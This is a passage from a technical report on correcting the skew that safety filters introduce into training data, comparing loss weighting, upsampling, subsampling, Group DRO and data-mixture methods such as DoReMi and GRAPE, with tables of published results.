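| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 |

After 32 epochs, the model correctly predicted every training token it was checked on, much like a classifier that has separated its training data. Its loss on new worked solutions rose, as it does in pretraining, but its test scores improved until it had memorized almost all of its training data. A developer might therefore have good reason to keep training until importance weights start to lose their effect.

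Many developers stop much earlier. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it for two epochs on more than two million examples, and DeepSeek used two or three epochs for R1. In the experiment above, two epochs left more than a fifth of the training tokens wrongly predicted. But the developers of another model, LIMO, used 15 epochs on a small, carefully chosen dataset, close to the number of epochs at which Olmo3-7B had fitted nearly all its training data.

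### Weights in models that predict sequences

Weights can also have little effect on a model that is far from fitting its data. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences of numbers. A hidden set of parameters, which they call a task, governed each sequence, and the model had to infer it from the numbers so far. Azizian and Hasan then weighted the training tasks so that rare ones counted about as much as common ones.

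The gains from reweighting were small. In linear regression, the weights slightly reduced errors on tasks very different from most of the training tasks. When the models predicted a randomly fluctuating quantity, the weights helped somewhat with one family of training distributions and hardly at all with another. The models saw new tasks at every step, so memorization can't explain the weak effect.

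Part of the explanation may be in Azizian and Hasan's theory. For an ideal model that has seen $T$ numbers from a task with probability $\pi$ in training, their limit on the error in identifying the task contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi}$$

For a task that makes up one in a thousand training examples, the logarithm is 6.9. Doubling the task's weight lowers it only to 6.2, and dividing by $T$ shrinks the difference further as the sequence gets longer. A language model may behave similarly. Extra weight on a dialect could make the model more likely to start writing in it, but have little effect once a long prompt has made the dialect obvious. However, these experiments used only numbers, and rare tasks were as easy to learn from as common ones, which may not be true of rare dialects.

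One experiment applied weights to a large language model, though not to correct for a safety filter. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own answers to reasoning questions. They estimated each answer's weight by dividing the model's average loss on a few human-written solutions by its loss on that answer. Average accuracy on six tests was 34.2% with weights and 34.0% without.

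Accuracy changed more on individual tests than on average. With weights, it rose from 27.9% to 37.0% on one set of school mathematics problems but fell on four of the other five tests. When the researchers instead used the same estimates to drop the 20% of answers whose weights were furthest from 1, average accuracy rose to 40.4%. They suspect that their estimates were good enough to rank the answers but too crude to use as multipliers on the loss.

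## Does resampling work better than weighting the loss?

It depends on whether the developer repeats rare examples or drops common ones. Repeating rare examples (upsampling) does the same job as weighting the loss, usually with less noise when the weights are large. Dropping common examples (subsampling) can change a classifier that fits its whole training set, which weights can't do. In tests on photographs, subsampling often helped rare groups a lot, but it discards more data on top of what the filter removed. To correct the skew from C4's word list this way, a developer would have to drop almost a third of the remaining pages.

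### Same average, different noise

Models usually train on small random batches, so each step uses an estimate of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.

Suppose we train the earlier one-number generator on 250 photographs of cats and 125 of dogs, drawing one at random at each step. At $\theta = 1/2$, the correct answer for a balanced target, the gradient is −2 on a cat and 2 on a dog.

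| Method | Chance of drawing a dog | Gradient from a cat | Gradient from a dog | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 1/3 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Upsampling dogs | 1/2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both methods keep $\theta$ at 1/2 on average, but the weighted steps vary a little more. If the filter had left only five dogs, the variance of the gradient would be about 52 with weights and still 4 with upsampling. With weights, a dog would turn up about once in 51 steps and produce a gradient of 51, so $\theta$ would drift towards cats and then jump back.

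An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give the general formulas. If group $k$ has a share $a_k$ of the target, a share $f_k$ of the training data and gradient $g_k$, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the target, the variances are

$$\text{weighted: } \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{f_k}\,g_k^2 - \bar g^2, \qquad \text{resampled: } \sum_k a_k\,g_k^2 - \bar g^2$$

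When the gradients are equally large in every group and average to zero, the ratio between the two variances is the average squared weight. This ratio is 1.125 for the 250 cats and 125 dogs. In the earlier example, where the filter removes 6% of the 12,000 pictures of men and 14% of the 8,000 pictures of women, it is only about 1.002.

Noise can also make training settle on the wrong answer. An and colleagues built a loss with two valleys, one for each group. The deeper valley belonged to a group that made up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so its examples needed a weight of 6. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, their formulas imply that the expected squared distance from the bottom of that valley shrinks by 45% per step with resampling but grows by 30% with weights. In their simulation, the weighted run soon left the deeper valley for the shallower one.

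A smaller learning rate would have kept the weighted run stable. For this loss, the largest stable rate is 2 with resampling and 2 divided by the group's weight with a weighted loss. A weight of 6 therefore cuts the largest stable rate to a sixth of its resampling value, while a weight of 1.05 barely lowers it.

Resampling also did better when An and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which of a bank's customers would open a deposit account. About eight customers refused for every one who accepted. On a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, upsampling scored 0.952, weighting the loss 0.931 and ordinary training 0.928. The researchers used the default settings of the training algorithm Adam, so tuning the learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

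### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

Language models provide a more extreme test, because some languages have thousands of times as much text as others. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on this problem in *Upsample or Upweight?*. They proved that if every step uses the whole dataset, any upsampling scheme has a matching set of loss weights that gives exactly the same loss. With random batches, the expected gradients still match, but they also proved that the weighted gradients have at least as much variance as the upsampled ones.

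That inequality holds only under some condition on the gradients. If the gradient in the pets example were −4 on a cat and 1 on a dog, the formulas above would give a variance of 4.5 with weights and 6.25 with upsampling. Rare groups probably have the larger gradients in most cases, at least until the model has memorized them.

In practice, Li and colleagues did find noisier gradients when they weighted the loss. They trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient's size across batches was 2.25 when they weighted the loss and 0.62 when they upsampled Romanian. The model also learned faster with upsampling, especially when the correction was large, although both methods reached the same loss on held-out text after enough training.

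Faster learning also led to earlier overfitting. When Romanian was paired with French and heavily upsampled, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. The proposed remedy, Cooldown, heavily upsamples rare languages in the first half of training, then samples each language in proportion to the size of its dataset.

They set the amount of upsampling with a temperature $\tau$, which makes each language's share proportional to its size raised to the power $1/\tau$. For the four languages below, $\tau = 5$ raises Swahili's share from 0.03% to about 9%. The table gives the model's loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

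| Sampling | English (2,733 billion tokens) | Italian (162 billion) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| $\tau = 5$ throughout | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

Cooldown had the lowest loss of the three methods on every language except English. How much worse it did on English is unclear, because another table in the paper gives a loss of 2.59 for the same method. In translation, Cooldown matched constant upsampling on the rarer languages and came close to proportional sampling on the common ones. Upsampling Romanian early worked better than upsampling it late. A single drop in temperature also beat two schedules that lowered it gradually.

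Upsampling has a limit when there are very few different examples to repeat. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found that networks trained with weight decay can become unable to tell rare classes apart once common classes are large enough. They proved, for a simplified network, that repeating the rare examples has the same effect on training as having more of them. They also trained networks on pictures of clothing, with 6,000 pictures in each of five classes and six in each of the others. Upsampling raised one network's accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%. But repeating each rare picture 1,000 times, which fully balanced the classes, did not give the best accuracy in any of their six experiments of this kind.

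### Why deleting examples can move the boundary

Upsampling doesn't solve the problem with classifiers that fit every training example, because copying examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary. Deleting examples can move it, since the deleted ones may include support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary.

Byrd and Lipton's experiment with cats and dogs fits this explanation. They deleted pictures of one animal or the other from the training data, which shifted the networks' predictions, even for pictures of other things and for random noise. Weighting the loss did not undo the shift. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

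*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the extremes of each class to explain why deleting cats can make a classifier better at recognizing dogs. Suppose a single number describes each animal, and the numbers for each species follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart for a boundary to separate the training examples. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the most dog-like cat and the most cat-like dog. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, so the larger class pushes the boundary toward the smaller one.

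How far the boundary is pushed depends on the imbalance. The most extreme of $n$ examples typically lies where only $1/n$ of the bell curve is further out. With 250 cats and 125 dogs, these extremes are 2.65 and 2.41 standard deviations from their centres, which puts the boundary about 0.12 standard deviations too close to the dogs. With only five dogs, the error would be about 0.9. Keeping equal numbers of cats and dogs removes this systematic error, although chance still moves the boundary. With 100,000 cats and 95,000 dogs, the error would be only about 0.006 standard deviations, so equalizing the numbers would gain almost nothing.

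The benefit of subsampling also depends on the data's distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling makes no systematic difference if the values have a fixed limit, as in a uniform distribution, because both classes soon contain examples close to the limit. Subsampling can also balance the scores of two classes merely by lowering the score of the more common one. In the earlier example where each photograph has a shared part and an individual part, new cats score 0.71 and new dogs 0.56. Deleting half of the cats lowers the score of new cats to 0.56 and leaves the score of new dogs unchanged.

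### Rare groups and shortcuts

The best-known evidence for subsampling is from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in CelebA. The training set had 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so a network could do well by using gender to predict hair colour. They measured the error on whichever of the four combinations of hair colour and gender the network classified least accurately.

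When the loss was weighted so that all four groups counted equally, larger networks did better on average but worse on the worst group. The smallest network, which still made training errors, got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while the largest, which fitted every training example, got more than 60% wrong. When the training set was instead cut to an equal number of photographs from each group, larger networks did better on both measures. A large network trained this way, on 3.4% of the photographs, had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small network trained with the weighted loss had almost the same average error, 11.3%.

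Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by how much a model must memorize. Suppose a dataset has 2,700 examples for which a shortcut works and 300 for which it fails. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize the 300 exceptions. If the real feature is noisy, a model that uses it might have to memorize a fifth of all examples, or 600, so the shortcut requires less memorization. If the developer keeps only 300 of the examples for which the shortcut works, a model using the shortcut still has to memorize 300, but one using the real feature has to memorize only 120. Weighting the loss instead leaves the counts at 300 and 600. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, and in simulations they found that larger models stopped hurting the worst group when the groups were the same size.

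Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*) tested resampling on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. One of their methods draws examples so that each batch has, on average, the same number from every group. They call it "reweighting", but it is a form of upsampling because it changes how often training uses an example rather than the example's loss. The last column of the table gives the drop in accuracy when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

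| Method | Average worst-group accuracy (%) | Drop with weak regularization (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Upsampling rare groups | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling common groups | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Subsampling common classes only | 69.6 | 8.5 |

Upsampling and subsampling performed equally well with well-chosen settings. Subsampling was much less sensitive to those settings, as the theory predicts, and each of its epochs took about a seventh as long. Group DRO, a more complicated method, averaged 80.5%, mainly because it did much better on one of the text datasets.

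Subsampling by class, for example to get equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, did worse than no correction. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this subsampling sometimes deleted most of the rarest groups. All the methods needed group labels in the validation data to choose good settings.

Later experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Hill and colleagues also found that balancing the groups helps the worst-off group. But their datasets have strong shortcuts, and the rarest groups are often tiny. A filter that makes one group 5% or even 50% rarer creates a much milder problem.

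### Balanced data for CLIP

A study of CLIP comes closer to the scale at which developers use safety filters. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion pairs of images and captions. Their algorithm assigns each pair a probability of staying in the dataset, chosen to equalize the numbers of men and women and remove any correlation between gender and occupation. It removed about 10% of the pairs.

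Balancing reduced two kinds of bias. The first was a tendency to prefer "man" or "woman" as the label for pictures that gave no evidence of either. Using balanced data for just the last 10% of training removed much of this bias. The second was the association between gender and occupation, which faded in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data. Whether the balanced data came first or last made little difference to this association.

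Much of the second bias remained. In one test, the researchers showed a model pictures of a man and a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often the model chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on everyday scenes. Removing correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, reduced the first bias but made the second worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones. They conclude that balancing should be combined with other methods.

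The balancing algorithm mostly removed pictures of people, so the models became better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, a test in which many pictures show people. A newer type of model, trained on better-matched pictures and captions, improved on both kinds of test after balancing. Its score for classifying objects, for instance, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

The researchers chose subsampling because of earlier work with classifiers and used it throughout, so the study doesn't show that it beats weighting the loss in CLIP. They expect that weighting could also work at this scale, because a model that sees each of billions of examples only a few times has little chance to fit them all.

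### What subsampling costs after a filter

In the pets example, matching the 125 dogs means dropping half of the 250 cats. That removes a third of the remaining photographs and leaves the developer with a quarter of the original collection. Weighting reduced precision only as much as losing 11% of the remaining photographs would.

More generally, subsampling can't bring back removed items, so it has to reduce every kind of item to the lowest retention probability among the kinds the developer wants to restore. The table shows the results of this rule for some of the earlier examples, with both dialects assumed to be equally common before filtering.

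| Example | Lowest retention probability | Overall retention probability | Remaining items dropped by subsampling (%) | Equivalent loss with weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.25 | 0.375 | 33 | 11 |
| Two dialects, losing 10% and 5% | 0.90 | 0.925 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| Pictures of women and men, losing 14% and 6% | 0.86 | 0.908 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| C4 pages labelled African American English | 0.63 | 0.92 | 32 | 0.02 |

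A developer could probably correct a skew of a few percent between two large groups by subsampling without much harm, though weighting would do even less. For a small group, subsampling would delete far more text than the filter did. C4's word list removed about 166,000 pages labelled as African American English, and restoring the label's original share by subsampling would mean deleting about 117 million other pages. Upsampling would restore it by adding about 132,000 copies of the labelled pages that survived. Chai and Xiong found that a second pass over the same text is nearly as useful as new text, which suggests that such light repetition would do little harm.

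Subsampling also discards many images when the weights differ from image to image, as OpenAI's do. To reproduce the weights exactly, a developer would keep each image with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. If the weights average 1 and the largest is 4, only a quarter of the images remain. Clipping the largest weights would keep more images but correct less of the skew.

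Drawing a new random subset of the common examples each epoch would avoid wasting them, but it would give up the special advantage of subsampling, because the classifier would eventually see every example and could fit them all. Idrissi and colleagues instead chose one subset before training and kept it.

That advantage matters less for generative models, because weights should keep most of their effect in ordinary pretraining, but it could matter in fine-tuning. In the earlier example of ten pictures of CEOs, eight of them men, weights had no effect on a model that had fitted every picture to its unique caption. Deleting six of the pictures of men would leave two of each gender for the model to generalize from, but it would also discard 60% of the data.

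## Do group-robust objectives do better than fixed weights?

Group-robust objectives beat fixed weights in some classifiers, mainly when one group is harder to fit than expected for its size. In the experiment closest to this topic, which retrained a safety filter on six varieties of English, most of the improvement came from balanced batches and very little from the group-robust objective. A group-robust objective also aims to help whichever group the model handles worst, even if the filter didn't affect that group, whereas importance weights aim to restore the proportions that the filter changed.

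### Extra weight for the worst-off group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the version of Group DRO that most later work uses. If $L_g(\theta)$ is a model's average loss on group $g$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

To reach it, the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, starting with equal weights that sum to 1. At each step it measures the groups' losses on a few examples and updates the weights:

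$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The algorithm then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The extra work adds less than 5% to the training time.

After training on the filtered photographs, the one-number generator from the pets example produces a cat with probability $\theta = 2/3$, so its loss is 0.41 on a cat and 1.10 on a dog. With $\eta = 1$, the update first multiplies the cats' weight by $e^{0.41} = 1.5$ and the dogs' by $e^{1.10} = 3$. The weights go from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 1.5, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The slope of the weighted loss is now −1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 3 = 1.5, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 completes the round by lowering $\theta$ from 0.67 to 0.52. Later steps push $\theta$ below 1/2, which makes cats the worse-off group, and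 the weights start to shift back toward cats. After a few swings, $\theta$ settles at 1/2.

Importance weights also led to 1/2, but only because half of the original collection was cats. If 80% had been cats, the target with importance weights would have been 0.8, while Group DRO would still have ended at 1/2.

### Results with classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA, and on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

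| Dataset | How training limited the fit | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
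| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero. Group DRO therefore had no worst-off group to favour, and it helped only on Waterbirds. It shares this weakness with fixed weights because it only changes the weights of the same examples. The theorem by Zhai and colleagues covers this case.

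The strong penalties, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual setting, kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Under ordinary training, the remaining errors were mostly in the small groups. On Waterbirds, the penalized network correctly classified only 36% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

None of this shows that changing weights beat fixed ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with a method that samples from each group equally often. They tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method. Equal sampling has the same aim as fixed weights inversely proportional to group size.

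| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Equal draws from each group (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the photographs, equal draws achieved most of the improvement, and the remaining differences are no more than about twice their statistical uncertainty. On MultiNLI, equal draws did slightly worse than no correction. The network fitted the rarest group extremely well at the expense of others, because the rarest group was not the hardest to fit. Group DRO avoids this by weighting groups according to their losses instead of their sizes. Idrissi and colleagues' later comparison with resampling fits this pattern.

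Group DRO can also be seen as finding good fixed weights. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights always leads to the same model. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) proved a weaker result for neural networks, that at any Group DRO solution the slope of the loss is zero for some fixed mixture of the groups. That point could be a maximum instead of a minimum, but they argue that this is unlikely in large networks. In practice, nobody knows the right mixture before solving the Group DRO problem.

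### Dialects in image-generation filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested Group DRO on a safety filter in *Not Safe for All*. They studied filters that check users' prompts to image generators, but a developer could run the same kind of classifier on the captions in training data.

They started with 2,216 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in Standard American English. A language model rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English. To check that the meaning had survived, a second model translated the rewrites back, and a third rated the harmfulness of the originals and the back-translations on a five-point scale. The ratings were identical for 95% of the pairs. No native speakers checked the dialects, so the rewrites may not resemble what people write.

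The table shows how often three filters flagged the prompts. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, LatentGuard compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts, and the third filter is OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T (%) | Harmful prompts flagged by LatentGuard (%) | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
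| African American | 32.4 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in Standard American English, but it flagged Jamaican English less often. If it filtered captions with the same error rates, harmless captions in Chicano English would need about 1.5 times the weight of standard ones (0.844 ÷ 0.563), close to the weight that C4's word list implied for African American English. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in most dialects. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although these prompts were harmful.

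Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the gaps. The researchers added random typos to each standard prompt until its CLIP embedding was as far from the original as the dialect version's was. The typos changed NSFW-T's rate of false flags by less than half a percentage point.

They then retrained DistilBERT, the small language model that NSFW-T is built on, to see what would remove the gaps. They kept the training set the same size but varied the share of Standard American English. Six varieties and two labels made 12 groups. Ordinary training drew random batches. A second method drew all 12 groups equally often but kept the ordinary loss. Group DRO used the same balanced batches and added the worst-group objective. The table gives averages over ten runs. Its last column is the average difference in false flags between a dialect and Standard American English.

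| Standard American share of training data (%) | Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap in false flags (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary training | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| 99.5 | Ordinary training | 84.6 | 5.2 |
| 99.5 | Balanced batches | 90.8 | 3.0 |
| 99.5 | Group DRO | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| 99 | Balanced batches | 99.7 | 0.1 |
| 99 | Group DRO | 99.9 | 0.0 |
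| 16.7 (all six equal) | Ordinary training | 99.95 | 0.0 |

Adding dialect examples made by far the biggest difference. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so a 0.5% share for the five dialects combined was about 21 prompts, or about two for each combination of dialect and label. Doubling the number per combination to about four closed nearly the whole gap, even with ordinary training.

At a share of 99.5%, balanced batches raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points, and the worst-group objective added another 0.7. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the balanced batches. But the standard deviation between runs was 17 to 20 points, so even the 6.2-point gain could be partly chance.

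The experiment was also a weak test of Group DRO. With $\eta = 0.01$, a group whose loss stayed 0.1 above the others' for all of the roughly 780 training steps would end up with only 2.2 times their weight. Most losses were probably near zero well before the end, so the weights may have stayed almost equal, which would make Group DRO nearly the same as balanced batches.

The task may also have been unusually easy, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and a single language model wrote all the dialect versions. A filter for real web text would probably need far more than four examples of each kind.

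### When the worst-off group is just the hardest

A group can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to how many of its examples survived the filter. Suppose dogs come in four equally common breeds while all cats look alike, and the one-number generator divides its probability for dogs equally among the breeds. Its loss is then $-\ln\theta$ on a cat and $-\ln\frac{1-\theta}{4}$ on a dog. Group DRO minimizes the larger of these losses, which makes them equal at $\theta = 1/5$. The generator would therefore produce four dogs for every cat, even if the original collection was half cats and nothing had been filtered out.

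Słowik and Bottou describe the same problem with pictures from a bad camera. The loss on that group stays high whatever the model does, so Group DRO trains almost entirely for it and lets every other group get nearly as bad. Their remedy is to subtract a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\big(L_g(\theta)-r_g\big)$$

One natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained only for group $g$ can reach. In the example, this is 0 for cats and $\ln 4$ for dogs, and the solution returns to $\theta = 1/2$. They also advise developers to check these separate models first. If a model trained only for a dialect performs unacceptably on that dialect, no choice of weights will help, because a shared model of the same kind can't do better.

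Safety filtering makes the constants harder to estimate. If few documents in a dialect survive, a model trained on them alone will do badly, and its high loss will make the dialect look inherently difficult. Group DRO would then put too little weight on the group that the filter harmed most.

Speech recognition provides a real example of Group DRO giving a large weight to a group that is already doing well. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models to transcribe several languages, using a loss that grows with the length of the recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so Group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model transcribed best. Their version divides each loss in the weight update by $q_g + \alpha$, the group's current weight plus a constant, so a group gains weight more slowly as its weight grows. If two groups always had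 losses of 1 and 4, ordinary Group DRO would eventually give the second all the weight, while this version with $\alpha = 0.1$ would give it 86%. This change and the use of batches of equal total length together reduced the error on the worst language by up to 47% compared with the researchers' other models.

Mislabelled items can also dominate the worst group's loss. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to determine the worst case and cites a method that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. Group DRO might give African American English extra weight because the mislabelled lists of search terms and artists' names are hard to predict. But discarding the highest-loss examples could also remove the least standard writing in the dialect.

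Developers sometimes want to favour hard material. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into groups by difficulty and uses Group DRO to train more on the groups where a language model does worst. To repair a filter's side effects this way, a developer would have to separate the difficulty the filter caused from the difficulty that was already there.

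### Choosing the mix of training text

Group DRO suits language models better than image classifiers in one respect, because language models usually keep a substantial loss on their training text. The best-known application to language models is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which uses Group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, such as Wikipedia or web pages.

DoReMi first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. It replaces the plain loss with the excess loss, which is how much the second model's loss on a token exceeds the reference model's, with negative values set to zero. This serves the same purpose as Słowik and Bottou's constants, because text that is unpredictable for every model has little excess loss. DoReMi discards the second model and uses the source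 weights, averaged over that model's training, to sample data for a much larger model.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. On five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, the large model scored an average of 6.5 points higher than a model trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's score in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

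The new mixture was very different from the old one.

| Source | Default share (%) | DoReMi share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 11.2 | 60.6 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Full biomedical papers | 10.7 | 0.5 |

The share of full biomedical papers fell to about one twenty-third of its default, a much larger cut than that made by O'Brien and colleagues' word list, which removed an estimated half of ordinary biology papers. Yet the large model predicted text from every source, including these papers, better than the model trained on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that what it learns from other sources carries over. A group's share of the data can therefore be a poor guide to how well the model performs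 on it, which is a reason to measure losses before restoring proportions.

Later tests of DoReMi gave mixed results. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tested two sets of DoReMi weights on the same collection of text. One improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.6% over the default mixture, and the other gave no improvement. Xie and colleagues had found earlier that using a reference model with a billion parameters led to a different mixture, dominated by another source of web text.

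Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi with taking equal amounts from each source. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. DoReMi lowered average perplexity slightly on three of them, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points on the others. None of the other existing methods they tested beat equal amounts on all six combinations. But these are averages over sources, and a method that protects the worst-off source might reasonably give up some average performance.

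Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *DataFlex*. They reimplemented DoReMi and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens. In both cases, DoReMi improved perplexity and MMLU accuracy over the default proportions. The computation required may still put developers off. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) argues that such methods may have to process a large part of the training text before the weights settle.

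DoReMi could also fail to correct the damage from a safety filter. If the filter removed most documents in a dialect, the reference model would learn that dialect poorly and have a high loss on it. The second model's excess loss would then be small, so DoReMi would not raise the dialect's weight. A reference model trained on more of the dialect, perhaps including removed documents that people checked and found harmless, would avoid this.

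Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) developed *GRAPE*, a method that needs no reference model. The developer supplies a small validation set for each target, such as a language or a type of question. GRAPE applies Group DRO to the targets, giving more weight to those whose loss is falling most slowly relative to its current size. It then takes more text from the sources that help most with those targets.

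In one experiment, the method used data from six widely used languages to train models to predict eight others, including Romanian and Ukrainian, and it did better than equal sampling on all eight. For Ukrainian, it learned to draw more on Russian. In English, a model with 700 million parameters trained with the method averaged 49.6% on six reasoning tests, compared with 48.1% for equal sampling.

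This approach suits filtered data better than ordinary Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. A developer could collect a few hundred reliable samples of each dialect and use the method to find the sources that help, without running an unreliable dialect classifier over the whole collection. The developer would still have to decide in advance which groups to protect, which OpenAI's image weights did not require. The method may also still favour hard groups, because at the larger of the two model sizes that Fan and colleagues tested, it ended up concentrating on a single difficult task late in training.

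## Is it better to change the filter, and can reweighting bring the harm back?

Changing the filter is usually the better repair if the developer can still do it, because it restores real examples that were removed, while reweighting can only amplify the ones that remain. Reweighting can also bring back some of the harm. It gives the most weight to the kinds of material that the filter removed most often, and what remains of that material is likely to include harmful items that the filter missed. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this effect. In the closest experiment, an image generator produced more unsafe images when its training data contained extra copies of unsafe images.

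### How weights multiply a filter's misses

Suppose a collection of a million images includes 10,000 of people wearing little or nothing. Half of these are explicit, and the rest are harmless pictures of beaches, sport and medicine. A filter removes 98% of the explicit images and 82% of the harmless ones, leaving 100 explicit and 900 harmless images from this group. It keeps 95% of the other 990,000 images, none of which are explicit.

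The filter has removed 90% of this kind of image, and a tenth of those left are harmful. Since 94.15% of the whole collection remains, each remaining image of this kind needs a weight of 0.9415 ÷ 0.10, or about 9.4, to restore the kind's original share. Each explicit image that the filter missed then also counts about 9.4 times.

| Training data | Explicit images' share of total weight (%) |
|---|---|
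| Unfiltered | 0.50 |
| Filtered, equal weights | 0.011 |
| Filtered, weighted towards the unfiltered data | 0.10 |
| Filtered, weighted towards the unfiltered data without explicit images | 0.05 |

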